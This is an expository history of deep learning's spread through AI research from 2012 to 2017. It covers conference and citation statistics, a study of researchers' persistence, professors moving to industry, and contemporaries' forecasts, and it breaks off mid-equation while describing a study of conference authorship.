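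The rest of the field took longer. In a collection of about 580,000 machine-learning papers from all kinds of outlets, six classic topics declined only after they had declined at ICML and NeurIPS, so figures from the leading conferences overstate how quickly the average researcher switched. The growth in deep-learning papers also came late. According to Stanford University's *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), their number had grown almost sixfold in five years on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers freely. By 2019 ICML was hosting at least seven workshops on deep learning alone, by Dotan and Milli's count.

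### Why language research switched later

A word, like a search term in advertising, means something on its own, so the middle layers of a network had less to add for text than for images. For decades, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had trained support vector machines and logistic regression on very long lists of hand-designed features, most of them zero. *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (Young, Hazarika and colleagues, 2017) describes these features as time-consuming to make and often incomplete. Because the lists had a separate position for every word, a system could not apply what it had learned about "dog" to "puppy".

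Neural networks replace each position with an embedding, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers that the network learns for each word. The best-known software for making embeddings is word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google published in 2013. In its simplest form it learns to predict a word w from a neighbouring word c:

p(w | c) = exp(u_w · v_c) / Σ_k exp(u_k · v_c)

v_c is the list of numbers for the neighbour, u_w is a second list for the word to predict, and the dot means multiplying the two lists position by position and adding the results. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If "barked" scores 3 next to "dog" and "meowed" scores 0, the model gives "barked" about 20 times the probability. Training raises the scores of words that occur together. Since "dog" and "puppy" appear next to the same words, their lists become similar, and what a system learns about one carries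 over to the other.

This training needs only ordinary, unlabeled text. A research group could download the finished embeddings and use them as the first layer of its own system, much as vision groups reused networks trained on ImageNet. But "good" and "bad" are often surrounded by almost the same words, so they can get almost the same embedding, which doesn't help a program that has to tell a good review from a bad one.

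The first strong results in language processing came from a company. In 2008, Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston, at NEC's American laboratories, showed that embeddings trained in advance helped with several language tasks. In 2011 they and their colleagues reported that a simple network beat most of the best systems at tasks such as finding the names in a text. University researchers were slow to follow. The shift to deep learning reached the main NLP conferences, ACL and EMNLP, in 2015, which Christopher Manning of Stanford singled out as the turning point. That was about four years after the 2011 paper, at least twice as long as the same change took in vision.

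### Dating the change in language research

The wording of language research papers supports a date around 2015 for the shift to neural networks. *Predicting Long-Term Citations from Short-Term Linguistic Influence* (2022) traced when words in the field changed meaning. "Representations", "network" and "decoder" took on new senses between 2013 and 2017, and "attention" narrowed from its everyday meaning to the neural-network technique around 2015. *The State of NLP Literature* (Mohammad, 2019) counted words in titles and found that neural terms gained the most from 2016 on, while statistical machine translation declined.

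The two main NLP conferences barely grew during this period. The table shows the number of accepted papers. The NIPS counts for 2015 and 2016 come from the MIT statistics, and the rest come from *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?*

| Year | ACL | EMNLP | ACL and EMNLP together | NIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 174 | 313 | 487 | 403 |
| 2016 | 230 | 265 | 495 | 568 |
| 2017 | 194 | 324 | 518 | 681 |

NIPS grew by 69 percent over these two years, while the two language conferences, ACL and EMNLP, grew by 6 percent. Neural papers at the language conferences must have taken places that would have gone to other work. These conferences grew much more later, with EMNLP accepting 549 papers in 2018 and 682 in 2019.

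Some of the change came from new people. Mohammad measured a researcher's academic age as the number of years since their first paper in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive. The median was three years for most of the period from 2007 to 2015 and then fell to two. Of those who published in 2018, 44.9 percent were doing so for the first time. Newcomers have no old habits to give up, so a field with this much turnover can change its methods even if many established members keep theirs.

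Some of the early neural papers were routine. According to *Highlights of EMNLP 2016*, many of the conference's papers on sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative) just applied the latest network to beat the previous best score. Researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) said that waves of such papers follow every successful method, and one who had worked in computer vision remembered a wave after AlexNet.

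Gururaja and colleagues interviewed 26 NLP researchers between November 2022 and May 2023, about two thirds of them from universities. Some blamed the field's focus on test scores for its long neglect of neural networks, which lasted until 2011. From about 2001 DARPA, the American defence research agency and a major funder of the field, had wanted measured progress every year, so ideas that did not score well at once were hard to fund. Others thought shared tests had done the field a great deal of good by ending the loyalty to methods that were elegant but worked badly. The interviews relied on memory, and the sample did not include people who had given up NLP, who might have given different accounts. One participant mentioned colleagues from linguistics departments who left because the focus on machine learning alienated them.

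The interviewees agreed more about software. Before shared tools existed, one said, researchers spent "like 90% of our time re-implementing papers". Google's TensorFlow, Facebook's PyTorch and several language toolkits changed that after 2015, and some teachers saw new students get started in a few weeks instead of six months. University groups thus switched to deep learning faster once companies had given away the tools, but they also came to depend on what those tools did well.

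Later changes in the field were faster still. In *Revealing the Technology Development of Natural Language Processing*, Zhang, Zhang and Wang (2026) used a program to extract the names of methods, datasets, measures and tools from 17,783 papers at three NLP conferences between 2000 and 2022. They scored each name by how often papers mentioned it together with other names, and found that new names reached high scores in less and less time. Google published a language network called BERT in 2018. Gururaja and colleagues calculate that by 2021, 46.7 percent of the papers in the ACL Anthology cited it. Some of those papers may have cited BERT without using it, but no earlier paper had come near that share.

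### What happened to 5,359 careers

Publication counts cannot show whether existing researchers changed their minds or newcomers outnumbered them. Bao, Lu and Li instead tracked each of the 5,359 scientists from 2003 to 2022. On average, the scientists had been publishing for more than ten years when deep learning took off.

The study's central measure is persistence, which scores how closely a scientist's new papers resemble that person's earlier ones:

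1. The researchers collect the titles and abstracts of a scientist's papers up to a given year, and separately those from the following year.
2. They draw a random sample from the larger set so that the two sets are the same size, because a small set compared with a large one tends to look less similar than it is.
3. SPECTER2, a language model trained on scientific papers and the citations between them, turns each set into numbers that represent its meaning, and the researchers compute how similar the two are.
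4. They repeat the sampling 1,000 times and take the average, on a scale from 0 to 100.

The average score was about 41. The measure captures change of any kind, so it reflects the adoption of deep learning only indirectly. A scientist who applied deep learning to an old problem would count as having moved, as would one who left neural networks for something else. A neural-network researcher who carried on with the same work would count as persistent.

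Bao, Lu and Li then estimated how persistence went together with two kinds of success, using an equation of this form:

y_it = β_1 P_it + β_2 (P_it × Post_t) + controls + α_i + γ_t + ε_it

P_it is the persistence of scientist i in year t, and Post_t is 1 from 2013 on and 0 before. The outcome y is either the number of papers the scientist published at the two conferences that year or those papers' citation rank, from 0 to 100, among papers at the same conference in the same year. The controls cover the scientist's previous results and the number, standing and familiarity of their co-authors. The term α_i accounts for everything about a scientist that stays constant, such as talent, so the equation compares each scientist with themselves in other years. The term γ_t accounts for conditions that affected everyone in a given year, and ε_it is the unexplained remainder.

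The table shows the difference that went with ten more points of persistence, worked out from the study's coefficients.

| Outcome | 2003 to 2012 | 2013 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | 0.23 more | 0.28 more |
| Citation rank (0 to 100) | no difference | 1.8 points lower |

Sticking to familiar work was associated with publishing more papers in both decades, but after 2012 it was also associated with fewer citations. The drop is modest, and the whole equation explains only about 3 percent of the variation in citation rank, so a researcher's choice of direction explained little of how often others cited a paper.

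The penalty also came late. When estimated separately for each year, it is close to zero from 2013 to 2015 and then grows, but only the 2022 estimate clearly differs from zero on its own. A researcher who ignored deep learning in 2014 therefore faced no measurable citation penalty that year. This may help explain why many machine-learning researchers were in no hurry to retrain, which would take time immediately while the reward was still years away.

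The study concludes that previously successful scientists and established teams adapted slowly. The evidence is much stronger for output than for reputation. Each additional paper in the previous year was associated with about 3.2 more points of persistence, while a citation rank ten points higher was associated with only 0.15 more. Scientists also stayed closer to their old work when they had many co-authors or had often written with them before. After 2013, teams adapted partly by bringing in people they had never worked with.

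These results support a narrower conclusion than the one the study draws. The estimates pool all 20 years and compare each scientist with the same scientist at other times. They show that people changed direction less after a productive year, in any period, but they do not directly show that the most prolific researchers, as a group, resisted deep learning after 2012.

Many of the 5,359 disappear from the data, which cover 1,398 of them in 2012, 588 in 2015 and 841 in 2022. Some of this drop comes from the study's design, because people had to publish before 2013 to be included but did not have to publish afterwards. Those who left were mostly junior people with few papers, and earlier persistence did not predict who left.

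The size of the penalty for persistence depends on what one assumes about the people who left. It would be slightly larger if they had kept their earlier citation level, and it would disappear if their later work had had no impact. Bao, Lu and Li consider the second assumption implausible because other researchers kept citing the older papers of those who left.

They also checked whether persistent scientists simply worked on subjects that were going out of fashion. When they compared papers only with others on the same topic from the same year, the penalty shrank by about a fifth. In another check, they paired 926 persistent scientists with 926 less persistent ones who had been similar before 2013. The persistent ones published 0.84 more papers a year, and their citation rank was about one point lower, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

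The researchers say that none of their methods proves cause and effect. They see only published papers, so they cannot tell whether reviewers preferred deep learning because it was fashionable or because the work was better. Citations at selective conferences are also an imperfect measure of the long-term value of unfashionable research. The researchers call the episode unusual because companies sped it up and computer science publishes through fast yearly conferences, and they warn against treating the results as a general rule for careers.

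Few scientists went to either extreme. About 60 percent of the observations after 2012 have a persistence score between 25 and 50, and only 4 percent have a score above 75. Most of these researchers changed their work considerably from one year to the next without abandoning it. They may have wanted both papers and citations, or they may have wanted to move further but found it too difficult. Bao, Lu and Li cannot distinguish between the two explanations. They point out that grant panels tend to favour extensions of existing work, so a scientist who changed direction could gain citations but lose funding.

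### Courses, and the people to teach them

Teaching changed in roughly the same order as research. Hinton taught neural networks in a free online course on Coursera in the autumn of 2012, when few universities offered anything similar. Stanford's course on convolutional networks, which Fei-Fei Li and the doctoral student Andrej Karpathy started in January 2015, grew from 150 students that year to 750 in 2017. Richard Socher began a Stanford course on deep learning for language in the spring of 2015, and by early 2017 the university had merged it into its main course on language processing, where neural networks had become the standard approach.

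Few professors had trained a deep network, so it was hard to find people to teach courses on the subject. Only 65 people submitted to the first ICLR, which suggests how few experts there were. The shortage was hard to fix because companies wanted the same people. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 21 percent of new AI PhDs in North America went to companies in 2004, and almost 70 percent in 2020.

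Companies then began to train some researchers themselves. In 2016 Google Brain took on its first 27 residents in a paid one-year programme, in which newcomers to deep learning did research alongside its staff. Facebook and Microsoft later set up similar programmes. Someone with a degree in physics or mathematics could now learn to do deep-learning research without joining a doctoral programme, and with far more computing power than most university groups had.

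### Professors with company posts

Several of the people who led the switch to deep learning in university vision research were soon working for companies. Hinton, LeCun and Ng had all taken company jobs by the middle of 2014, though Hinton and LeCun kept their university positions. In October 2014, weeks after Oxford did well in the ImageNet contest, Google's DeepMind hired Zisserman and Simonyan by buying their small company. Zisserman stayed on at Oxford part-time. Girshick, who had developed R-CNN at Berkeley, went to Microsoft.

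A university could adopt deep learning quickly and then lose the people who taught it. The economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin tracked AI professors who left North American universities for companies between 2004 and 2018. They found that students at the affected universities went on to found fewer AI start-ups and raise less money. The effect was significant for specialists in deep learning.

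Kotseruba, Papagelis and Tsotsos (2021), in *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision*, measured company participation in 14,686 papers from five vision conferences. The share of papers with at least one company author rose from under 20 percent in 2010 to over 40 percent in 2019. Nearly all of the increase came from company-university collaborations, which grew from 15 to 37 percent of papers. Papers by company researchers alone stayed between 2 and 6 percent.

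The change was greater among the most influential researchers. Kotseruba and colleagues ranked authors by their position in the co-authorship network and took the top 100 in each year. About 20 of them had company ties in 2010, and nearly 60 did in 2019. An author counted as an industry researcher after a single paper with a company, so many of the 60 were probably professors with a part-time post or a joint project. Kotseruba and colleagues also found that industry and academic papers covered similar topics, but that researchers strongly preferred to cite the industry ones.

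Counts like these depend heavily on definitions. Kotseruba and colleagues quote informal tallies in which the share of ICML papers with a company author rose from 20–25 percent in 2017 to 45 percent in 2018, while another analyst found only 22 percent at ICML and NeurIPS in 2019. The Kotseruba team's own figures are more reliable because they corrected affiliations by hand for the more than half of papers where the software had failed.

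### Who built the leading models

Universities lost their lead most clearly in producing models. Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, examined 173 notable language and vision models. To qualify, a model had to have at least 1,000 citations, wide acceptance among researchers, the best performance of its time and use in large projects. University teams produced most of these models around 2012, but in 2022 they produced two, while companies produced 25.

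The last of those criteria favours companies, which run more large projects than universities do. But it can hardly explain a ratio of 25 to two, because it also applied in 2012, when universities were ahead. The largest models came from universities before 2010 and from companies or joint teams afterwards. Companies have stayed ahead. Stanford's AI Index for 2025, which uses a different list, attributed nearly 90 percent of the notable models of 2024 to industry, up from 60 percent in 2023.

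Liang and colleagues also studied AI conference papers and found that purely academic teams still wrote most of them in 2020. Of the papers published in 2015, those by company teams were 74 percent more likely than academic ones to be among the most cited tenth five years later. Academic papers more often combined earlier work that researchers seldom cite together, which Liang and colleagues use as a sign of novelty. In 2020 the median academic paper scored 2.8 times as high on this measure as the median company paper. Unusual combinations of references are an uncertain sign of originality, but they do suggest that university researchers were drawing on a wider range of earlier work.

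## What researchers said about the pattern between 2012 and 2017

In 2012 researchers mostly debated how much deep learning could do, and few asked why companies were putting it into products so quickly. The relationship between companies and universities became a common topic only after Google and Facebook hired some of the best-known professors. Nearly everyone who commented had something at stake, so it matters who each of them worked for.

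### 2012: a launch and a first objection

When Google launched its neural-network speech recogniser on Android phones in August 2012, Vanhoucke, a research scientist at the company, wrote a post linking its early release to a "philosophy of integrated research" that brought new work to users first. Researchers had first recognised speech sounds with neural networks in the late 1980s, but what he called a "20-year dry-spell" followed. He wrote that it ended because of larger collections of speech, faster computing and a better understanding of how to scale up the training. The post was partly an advertisement, since one of his examples of fast computing was Google's own new cloud service.

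In November 2012, Markoff (2012) reported in The New York Times that technology companies were seeing "startling gains" in computer vision, speech recognition and the search for new drugs. University of Toronto students had produced two of those results by winning the ImageNet challenge and a drug-discovery contest run by the pharmaceutical company Merck. The article's opening could therefore lead readers to credit companies with discoveries they were only beginning to adopt.

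Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, replied in The New Yorker the same month. He accepted that deep learning was good at recognising syllables and objects, but objected that it was only one part of what an intelligent machine would need, because it had no obvious way to represent causes or reason logically. That was a fair description of the networks of 2012, but much larger networks trained with backpropagation now solve long reasoning problems. In Nautilus in December 2018, Marcus wrote that he had given deep learning "some (but not infinite) credit" since 2012.

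### LeCun's two jobs

LeCun at first turned Facebook down. He told Ball, who interviewed him for New York University when he took the job, that he could not do some kinds of work in industry, such as robotics and computational neuroscience, the study of the brain through mathematical models. He agreed after Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, offered him an ambitious new laboratory and let him stay in New York and keep a part-time post at the university. At Facebook, LeCun planned to lead the projects that suited a company, while his university group moved from applications towards principles. But Facebook's laboratory took up robotics in 2019.

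In early 2014 LeCun told Piatetsky, in *Interview with Yann LeCun, Deep Learning Expert, Director of Facebook AI Lab*, that the networks behind most new products were "altogether not very different" from those of the late 1980s. He said researchers could now run very large networks on fast GPUs and train them on millions of examples, with a few new tricks such as dropout. He also disputed the common belief that neural networks had only just become useful, and pointed to the bank-cheque readers he had helped build at Bell Labs.

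Despite his new job, LeCun was cautious about deep learning's future. He told Piatetsky (2014), in *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*, that researchers with a new method feel as if they are on a motorway when they are really driving through thick fog towards a brick wall. Earlier waves, including the first neural networks and support vector machines, had all ended in hype and then a backlash, and he thought deep learning might go the same way. It has not done so yet. He also predicted that many top universities would have data science departments within ten years. That came true in substance, though the names vary. The University of Virginia opened a School of Data Science in 2019, and Berkeley created a college with data science in its title in 2023.

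### Jordan's doubts about what companies need

Michael Jordan, a statistician and machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, answered questions on Reddit on September 10, 2014. He was friendlier to deep learning than his reputation as a doubter suggests. In answers collected in FastML's *Michael Jordan on deep learning*, he called convolutional networks "just a plain good idea" and welcomed the recognition that LeCun, a long-time friend, was getting.

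But when Jordan consulted for companies, he used neural networks "surprisingly rarely", because the companies' problems seldom involved recognising patterns. They wanted to know how to get an answer of a given accuracy within a fixed time, however much data they had. They also needed to put error bars on the results of a database query, detect when a running system had broken, or show by experiment that one thing caused another. He thought deep learning could perhaps help with such problems, but he found simpler methods much easier to understand.

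Jordan's experience is compatible with the fast launches in speech and photo search, because companies that hire a statistician are a different sample from Google's speech team. It is evidence that the companies' lead was narrow in 2014.

On October 3 Jordan told Gomes (2014), in *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data*, that deep learning was "largely a rebranding of neural networks" and that "revolutionary" was an overwrought word for it. He said a computer could recognize a dog in a picture but was still far from describing many objects in one scene and how they related to each other. The low scores in the ImageNet detection task showed that this was true at the time. Jordan also said that Google's search engine could not answer a question about the second-biggest city in California that is not near a river. Chatbots now routinely answer such questions.

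Jordan's main forecast was a "big-data winter". He thought companies were promising too much without measuring their errors, and he expected people to say within two to five years that big data had come and gone. No such collapse had come by 2019, and investment in machine learning grew. Jordan kept his view. According to AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), he argued in a 2018 essay that the AI revolution had not happened yet, and added to the argument in a 2021 interview.

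LeCun shared one of Jordan's complaints. Jordan said that claims about deep learning working like the brain were false, and LeCun told the same magazine in 2015 that "It works just like the brain" was his least favourite description of it, according to Rough Type's *Brains, real and metaphorical*. LeCun thought such talk led to hype, and that earlier AI winters had come from people promising what they could not deliver.

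### The joint interview at NIPS 2014

In December 2014, Hinton, LeCun and Bengio gave a joint podcast interview at the NIPS conference. By then Hinton worked for Google and the University of Toronto, and LeCun for Facebook and New York University, while Bengio still worked only for the University of Montreal, according to Robohub's *Talking Machines* (2015). KDnuggets' *Talking Machine* summarizes the interview, with quotations that look roughly transcribed.

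Bengio recalled that around 2000 he "had to twist my students' arms" to get them to work on neural networks, because they feared reviewers would reject their papers. LeCun said he told a 2011 MIT workshop on the future of computer vision, "In five years, all of you will be learning your features." He later joked that he had been wrong because it took only three years, and the ImageNet results of 2013 and 2014 support him.

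The three also expected unsupervised learning, in which a network learns from examples without labels, to dominate in the future. LeCun conceded that most commercial successes so far had come from labelled data. Whether the forecast came true depends on how unsupervised learning is defined. Today's large language models get most of their training by predicting the next word in ordinary text, which needs no human labels. But Hinton said in 2017 that he counted this kind of prediction as supervised, because the next word serves as the label.

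### The panel in Lille, July 2015

At a workshop during the 2015 ICML conference in Lille, six researchers discussed whether universities could keep up with companies. Kyunghyun Cho, one of the organisers, paraphrased the discussion from notes in *Brief Summary of the Panel Discussion at DL Workshop @ICML 2015* (2015). He was then moving from Bengio's group in Montreal to New York University.

LeCun, speaking as head of Facebook's laboratory, expected the gap in computing infrastructure to shrink. Cho was more pessimistic, and he was right, since companies' share of the leading models kept rising. According to *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (Schneier, 2026), Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent $380 billion on AI in 2025.

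Others thought that universities could manage with less:

- Kevin Murphy of Google compared university researchers to the Russians in the space race, whose lack of resources might force them to find better ideas. This was partly right. A Berkeley paper of 2020 helped establish diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise step by step, but the transformer, the design behind large language models, came from Google.
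- Neil Lawrence of the University of Sheffield said that most companies had more data than they could cope with, which left university researchers plenty to do.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested working on problems such as games, where a computer can generate its own data.
- Jürgen Schmidhuber, of the Swiss research institute IDSIA, expected the code for intelligent machines to be so short that high-school students would play with it. Students can now write a small language model in a few hundred lines, but they cannot afford to train a leading one.

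LeCun said company laboratories should publish their work because doing so advances research, attracts staff, and helps the company stay ahead of its rivals. By 2023, OpenAI and Google had become less open and were releasing few technical details of their largest models.

The panel expected no new "winter" for neural networks, and none has come. Cho's reason was that products such as Google Voice already used them ("I mean, it works!"). This argument is weaker than it sounds, because LeCun's neural-network cheque readers did not prevent the previous winter.

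### Forecasts about language

The speakers disagreed most about language. LeCun, who by then spent only one day a week at New York University, said in MIT Technology Review's *Teaching Machines to Understand Us* (August 2015) that virtual helpers with an unprecedented command of language would arrive in two to five years. At the time, one of his laboratory's best systems could read a very simple summary of *The Lord of the Rings* and answer questions such as "Where is the ring?"

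OpenAI's GPT-3, which was far more fluent than any earlier language model, came out in mid-2020, just inside the range LeCun had predicted. ChatGPT, the first such assistant to reach a mass public, followed in November 2022, about two years after that range ended. Facebook's assistant, M, depended on human operators and closed in January 2018. LeCun also expected the sceptics to lose the argument sooner: "Within a year or two it will be the end." This was about right for people who built language systems, most of whom had switched to deep learning by 2017, though public critics carried on.

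The article also quoted two doubters. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, said conversation needed logic and planning, which were very different from sorting images and sounds into categories. Marcus, who now had an AI start-up as well as his university post, thought people might never have enough data for language. He was thinking of carefully labelled examples, and he was wrong about language because models could learn so much from unlabelled text.

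### Manning and the tsunami

Christopher Manning of Stanford was president of the main association of language-processing researchers in 2015. At the end of that year, in *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning*, he described deep learning as a "tsunami" that had just hit the field's conferences. He reported that Lawrence, at the Lille workshop, had compared NLP to a rabbit in the headlights, waiting for deep learning to flatten it.

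Manning also quoted two predictions that Hinton made on Reddit in November 2014. KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA* (2014) describes Hinton as a Toronto professor and part-time Google researcher. He said he would be disappointed if no system could watch a YouTube video and tell its story within five years. In November 2019 programs could caption short clips, but they could not reliably tell the story of longer videos until several years later. Hinton also expected a translating chip that would fit in a person's ear within a few years. Translating earphones now exist, though a phone usually does most of the processing.

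Manning pointed out that deep learning had not cut errors in language tasks by the 25 or 50 percent seen in speech and images. One explanation he offered was that gains that large might only be possible in signal processing, where the input is raw sound or pixels. Another was that most of the gains in language so far had come from word embeddings rather than from networks with many layers.

Embeddings addressed a problem with older language models, which relied on counts of how often short sequences of words occurred. A vocabulary of 20,000 words has 400 million possible pairs and 8 trillion possible triples, so most sequences never appear in the training text and the model has no counts for them. With embeddings of 100 numbers per word, the whole vocabulary takes only 2 million numbers, and the model can treat a new sequence like similar ones it has already seen.

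On Reddit in 2014, Jordan had expressed two doubts about deep learning for language. He found the results weaker than in vision, and was not convinced that combining huge amounts of data with "black-box" learning was the way forward. Manning agreed with the first doubt but not the second. Later results went against both. Google's neural translation system of 2016 was a large improvement on its predecessor, and the large language models that followed are huge networks trained on huge amounts of text.

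Manning advised NLP researchers, "Don't panic". He thought it was good for NLP that the most influential people in machine learning considered language the problem to work on. He also argued that the field was about language, not finding the best learning method, so its problems would remain whatever method won. He wanted researchers to spend less effort on beating the last test score and more on the structure of language.

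His example was words ending in "-ing". In Jane Austen's phrase "the collecting and transcribing all the riddles", "collecting" follows an article, as a noun would, but also has an object, as a verb would. A system that must label each word a noun or a verb gets this one wrong either way, but a list of numbers can place it somewhere between the two.

Manning was right that language would become central to AI, but less right about the value of his field's specialized knowledge. The strongest systems now learn from plain text and do not need the grammatical annotations his colleagues were designing.

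### Lawrence's quiet revolution

In January 2016 Lawrence, still at Sheffield, said that most machine learning in companies was not deep learning. He thought the important change had begun around 2003, when Google started applying simple methods such as logistic regression to huge datasets, mainly to predict which ads people would click. He called this the "quiet revolution" and said the improvements were worth billions. In his account, companies had led in using machine learning for years before deep learning became popular.

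He also advised anyone with only tens of thousands of examples to use a support vector machine, unless they could build on a network someone else had trained. Building on a trained network is now normal practice for images and text, but engineers still often prefer older methods such as decision trees for tables of data.

### Who would teach the next generation

Worries about companies hiring academics grew slowly. In May 2014 LeCun remarked in passing that Hinton "spends more time at Google than in Toronto now", according to FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*. By April 2016 Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, was warning of a "seed corn" problem, in which universities would lack the staff to train future researchers. The Economist's *Million-dollar babies* (2016) reported his warning. It also reported hopes that OpenAI, founded as a non-profit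 the previous December, would combine a university's focus on research with a company's practical aims and publish its results. Moore left Carnegie Mellon for Google at the end of 2018, and by 2023 OpenAI had largely stopped publishing the details of its best models.

In a 2017 interview for Ng's online course, Hinton blamed the universities. He said computer science departments had grown up around programming, in which a person tells the computer what to do. In deep learning, a person instead shows the computer examples and it works out what to do, and Hinton expected this to become just as important. He therefore thought about half the people in a department should work on it, and said over half the applicants to some top doctoral programmes already wanted to. But he said most departments were slow to recognise its importance, and his own in Toronto thought a few people working on it were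 enough.

Hinton argued that there were too few professors to teach everyone who needed to learn, so companies had to do much of the training, as Google did through its residency programme. He worked for Google himself, but he treated company training as a temporary substitute and suspected that universities would eventually catch up. Universities have largely caught up in teaching. Carnegie Mellon began an undergraduate degree in AI in 2018, and MIT announced a new college of computing with 50 additional faculty posts the same year. Universities have not caught up in building the largest models, which Hinton did not predict.

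Drawing on a New York Times report, Slate wrote in *Silicon Valley Is Gobbling Up A.I. Experts* (October 2017) that four well-known Stanford researchers had left or taken leave in recent years. At the University of Washington, six of 20 AI professors were on full or partial leave to work in industry. Slate asked who would teach the next generation.

Gofman and Jin's study of departing professors later showed that the worry was reasonable. A follow-up described in Simon Business School's *The AI brain drain* found that professors who took part-time company posts had a worse effect than those who left entirely, because they had less time for students but still held posts that the university could otherwise fill. LeCun had told Ball that his arrangement with Facebook was attracting students and staff to New York University. Both may be true, since a famous professor can help one university even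 if such arrangements do harm on average.

### A wall at the end of 2017

By the end of 2017, some people in the field thought progress was slowing. François Chollet, a Google engineer who wrote a popular deep-learning software library, said that speech and vision had reached diminishing returns. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) quoted Chollet, argued that the method might be approaching its limits, and claimed to have anticipated this in 2012.

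His best evidence was an experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested 16 neural networks that answered questions about a short passage. They added one misleading sentence to each passage. For instance, they added a sentence about a player called Jeff Dean in an invented "Champ Bowl" to a paragraph about Super Bowl quarterbacks. Average accuracy fell from 75 to 36 percent, so the networks had been matching surface patterns more than understanding the text. The weakness was real, but it did not stop progress in general. Larger networks, trained on far more text, improved greatly on such tasks within a few years.

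### What Hinton remembered later

Hinton's later accounts mostly match the record, but several of his judgements have become firmer. After winning the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, he told Mitchell that by 2010 it was clear that neural networks were the right way to build acoustic models. But Microsoft's Switchboard result, the strongest public evidence, came out in 2011, and in August 2012 Vanhoucke wrote that evidence of the method's practicality had only recently begun to emerge.

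He also said it was clear by about 2015 that neural networks would do everything, including language. Even his ally Bengio was less sure at the time, telling the Lille panel that deep learning had made huge progress in language processing in the past year but had not yet revolutionised it. Hinton remembers Marcus writing around then that neural networks would never handle language. Marcus made a milder claim to MIT Technology Review in August 2015, saying that language might be a field with too little data.

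Accounts of why LeCun's lab did not win the 2012 ImageNet contest have also changed. In 2015 LeCun said, "To some extent this should have come out of my lab," and blamed his students' graduation schedules and other commitments. Hinton later said the students had all declined to enter. The two accounts may describe the same events, but Hinton's makes the students sound less willing than LeCun's does.

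Hinton now says that nobody at Stanford or Berkeley worked on neural networks before they became popular, and that at Berkeley "Mike Jordan made sure of that". The claim about Stanford is too strong, because Ng was a professor there, and in 2014 LeCun named him among the people whose work had revived interest in neural networks in 2006 and 2007. Jordan's public comments in 2014 were sceptical but not hostile, though they aren't evidence of what he said about hiring years earlier.

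Hinton's complaint about Toronto has also grown since 2017, when he said that his department wanted too few people in deep learning. In the podcast he called it "one of the last departments to accept that neural networks really worked". He gave the example of his former student Ruslan Salakhutdinov, who had an offer from Harvard but wanted to return to Toronto. The department had an opening in machine learning, but its AI group said that its quota for neural networks was full and that it needed people in other areas, such as knowledge representation. Salakhutdinov got a post in statistics instead and later left for Carnegie Mellon.

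The department probably turned Salakhutdinov down before AlexNet's ImageNet result, since he joined the Toronto faculty in 2011. At that time, most computer scientists outside speech recognition still had good reason to doubt neural networks. Hinton was unsure of the date and settled on 2012 or 2013, which would put the refusal at about the time of AlexNet or after it.

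## Why companies moved first: the explanations tested

Some university departments were slow to change, as Hinton's story about Toronto's hiring quota suggests, but that can't fully explain the companies' lead. It can't explain why Google put a neural network into Android phones in 2012 and then left much of its ranking of ads and apps to older methods for years, or why university vision researchers changed their methods in about a year. An explanation also has to cover the 1990s, when AT&T had networks reading cheques and the rest of industry took little notice.

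### Spark, catalyst and fuel

In his June 2013 slides, Vanhoucke gave three causes for the revival of neural networks in speech recognition. The "spark" was the deep belief network, the pretrained kind that the Toronto students brought with them. Its early successes justified a second look at neural networks. The "catalyst" was the GPU. His group's first experiment, in the summer of 2011, would have taken a year on an ordinary processor, and nobody was then seriously trying to split such training across many processors. The "fuel" was data. A team with plenty of examples could "predictably hit good performance" without the long adjustment of settings otherwise needed to prevent overfitting.

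Since pretraining proved unnecessary, any group with a GPU and a few hundred hours of speech could have revived neural networks. Companies were not the only groups with GPUs and labelled speech, so Vanhoucke's list explains when the revival happened better than who came first.

### Computing power

Neural networks need a lot of computing, and companies can buy more computers than professors can. This matters because nobody can do much research when each experiment takes a year, as in Vanhoucke's estimate.

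But the Toronto group overcame a similar barrier with two gaming cards. Hinton told Mitchell that a GPU ran such programs about thirty times as fast as an ordinary processor, which he had learned from a former student in about 2006. At that rate, a year of computing on an ordinary processor would take about 12 days on one card. AlexNet took five to six days to train on two cards, equivalent to roughly 330 days on one processor. The comparison is rough, because published estimates of the speed-up ranged from ten to a hundred. Still, an experiment at one of the world's richest companies and one in a student's bedroom seem to have needed similar amounts of computing, and the student's hardware cost about $1,000.

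Computing power mattered more once a company wanted to go beyond the first result. *Summary and Future Directions* (2016), the closing chapter of a textbook by Microsoft speech researchers, reports that a network trained on 309 hours of telephone calls outperformed a Gaussian mixture system trained on 2,000 hours. Training the network on all 2,000 hours would improve it further, but that required training in parallel. Microsoft trained 3.3 times as fast with four GPUs, which a university could also have bought. Google used clusters of ordinary processors on a scale that few universities could match.

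### Who published at AI conferences after 2012

The most detailed test of the computing explanation concerns research papers, not products. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) asked whether the rise of deep learning had changed who published AI research. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer-science conferences held between 2000 and 2019. Ten were AI conferences, such as NeurIPS and CVPR, and the other 47 covered subjects such as algorithms and mobile computing. They treated AlexNet's win as a sudden shock that affected the AI conferences and left the others largely unaffected.

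For each conference and year, they counted the papers with at least one author from a given group, such as the 46 technology companies in Fortune's Global 500. They then fitted this equation:

Y_it = δ_it θ_it + x_it β + λ_i · f_t + α_i + η_t + ε_it

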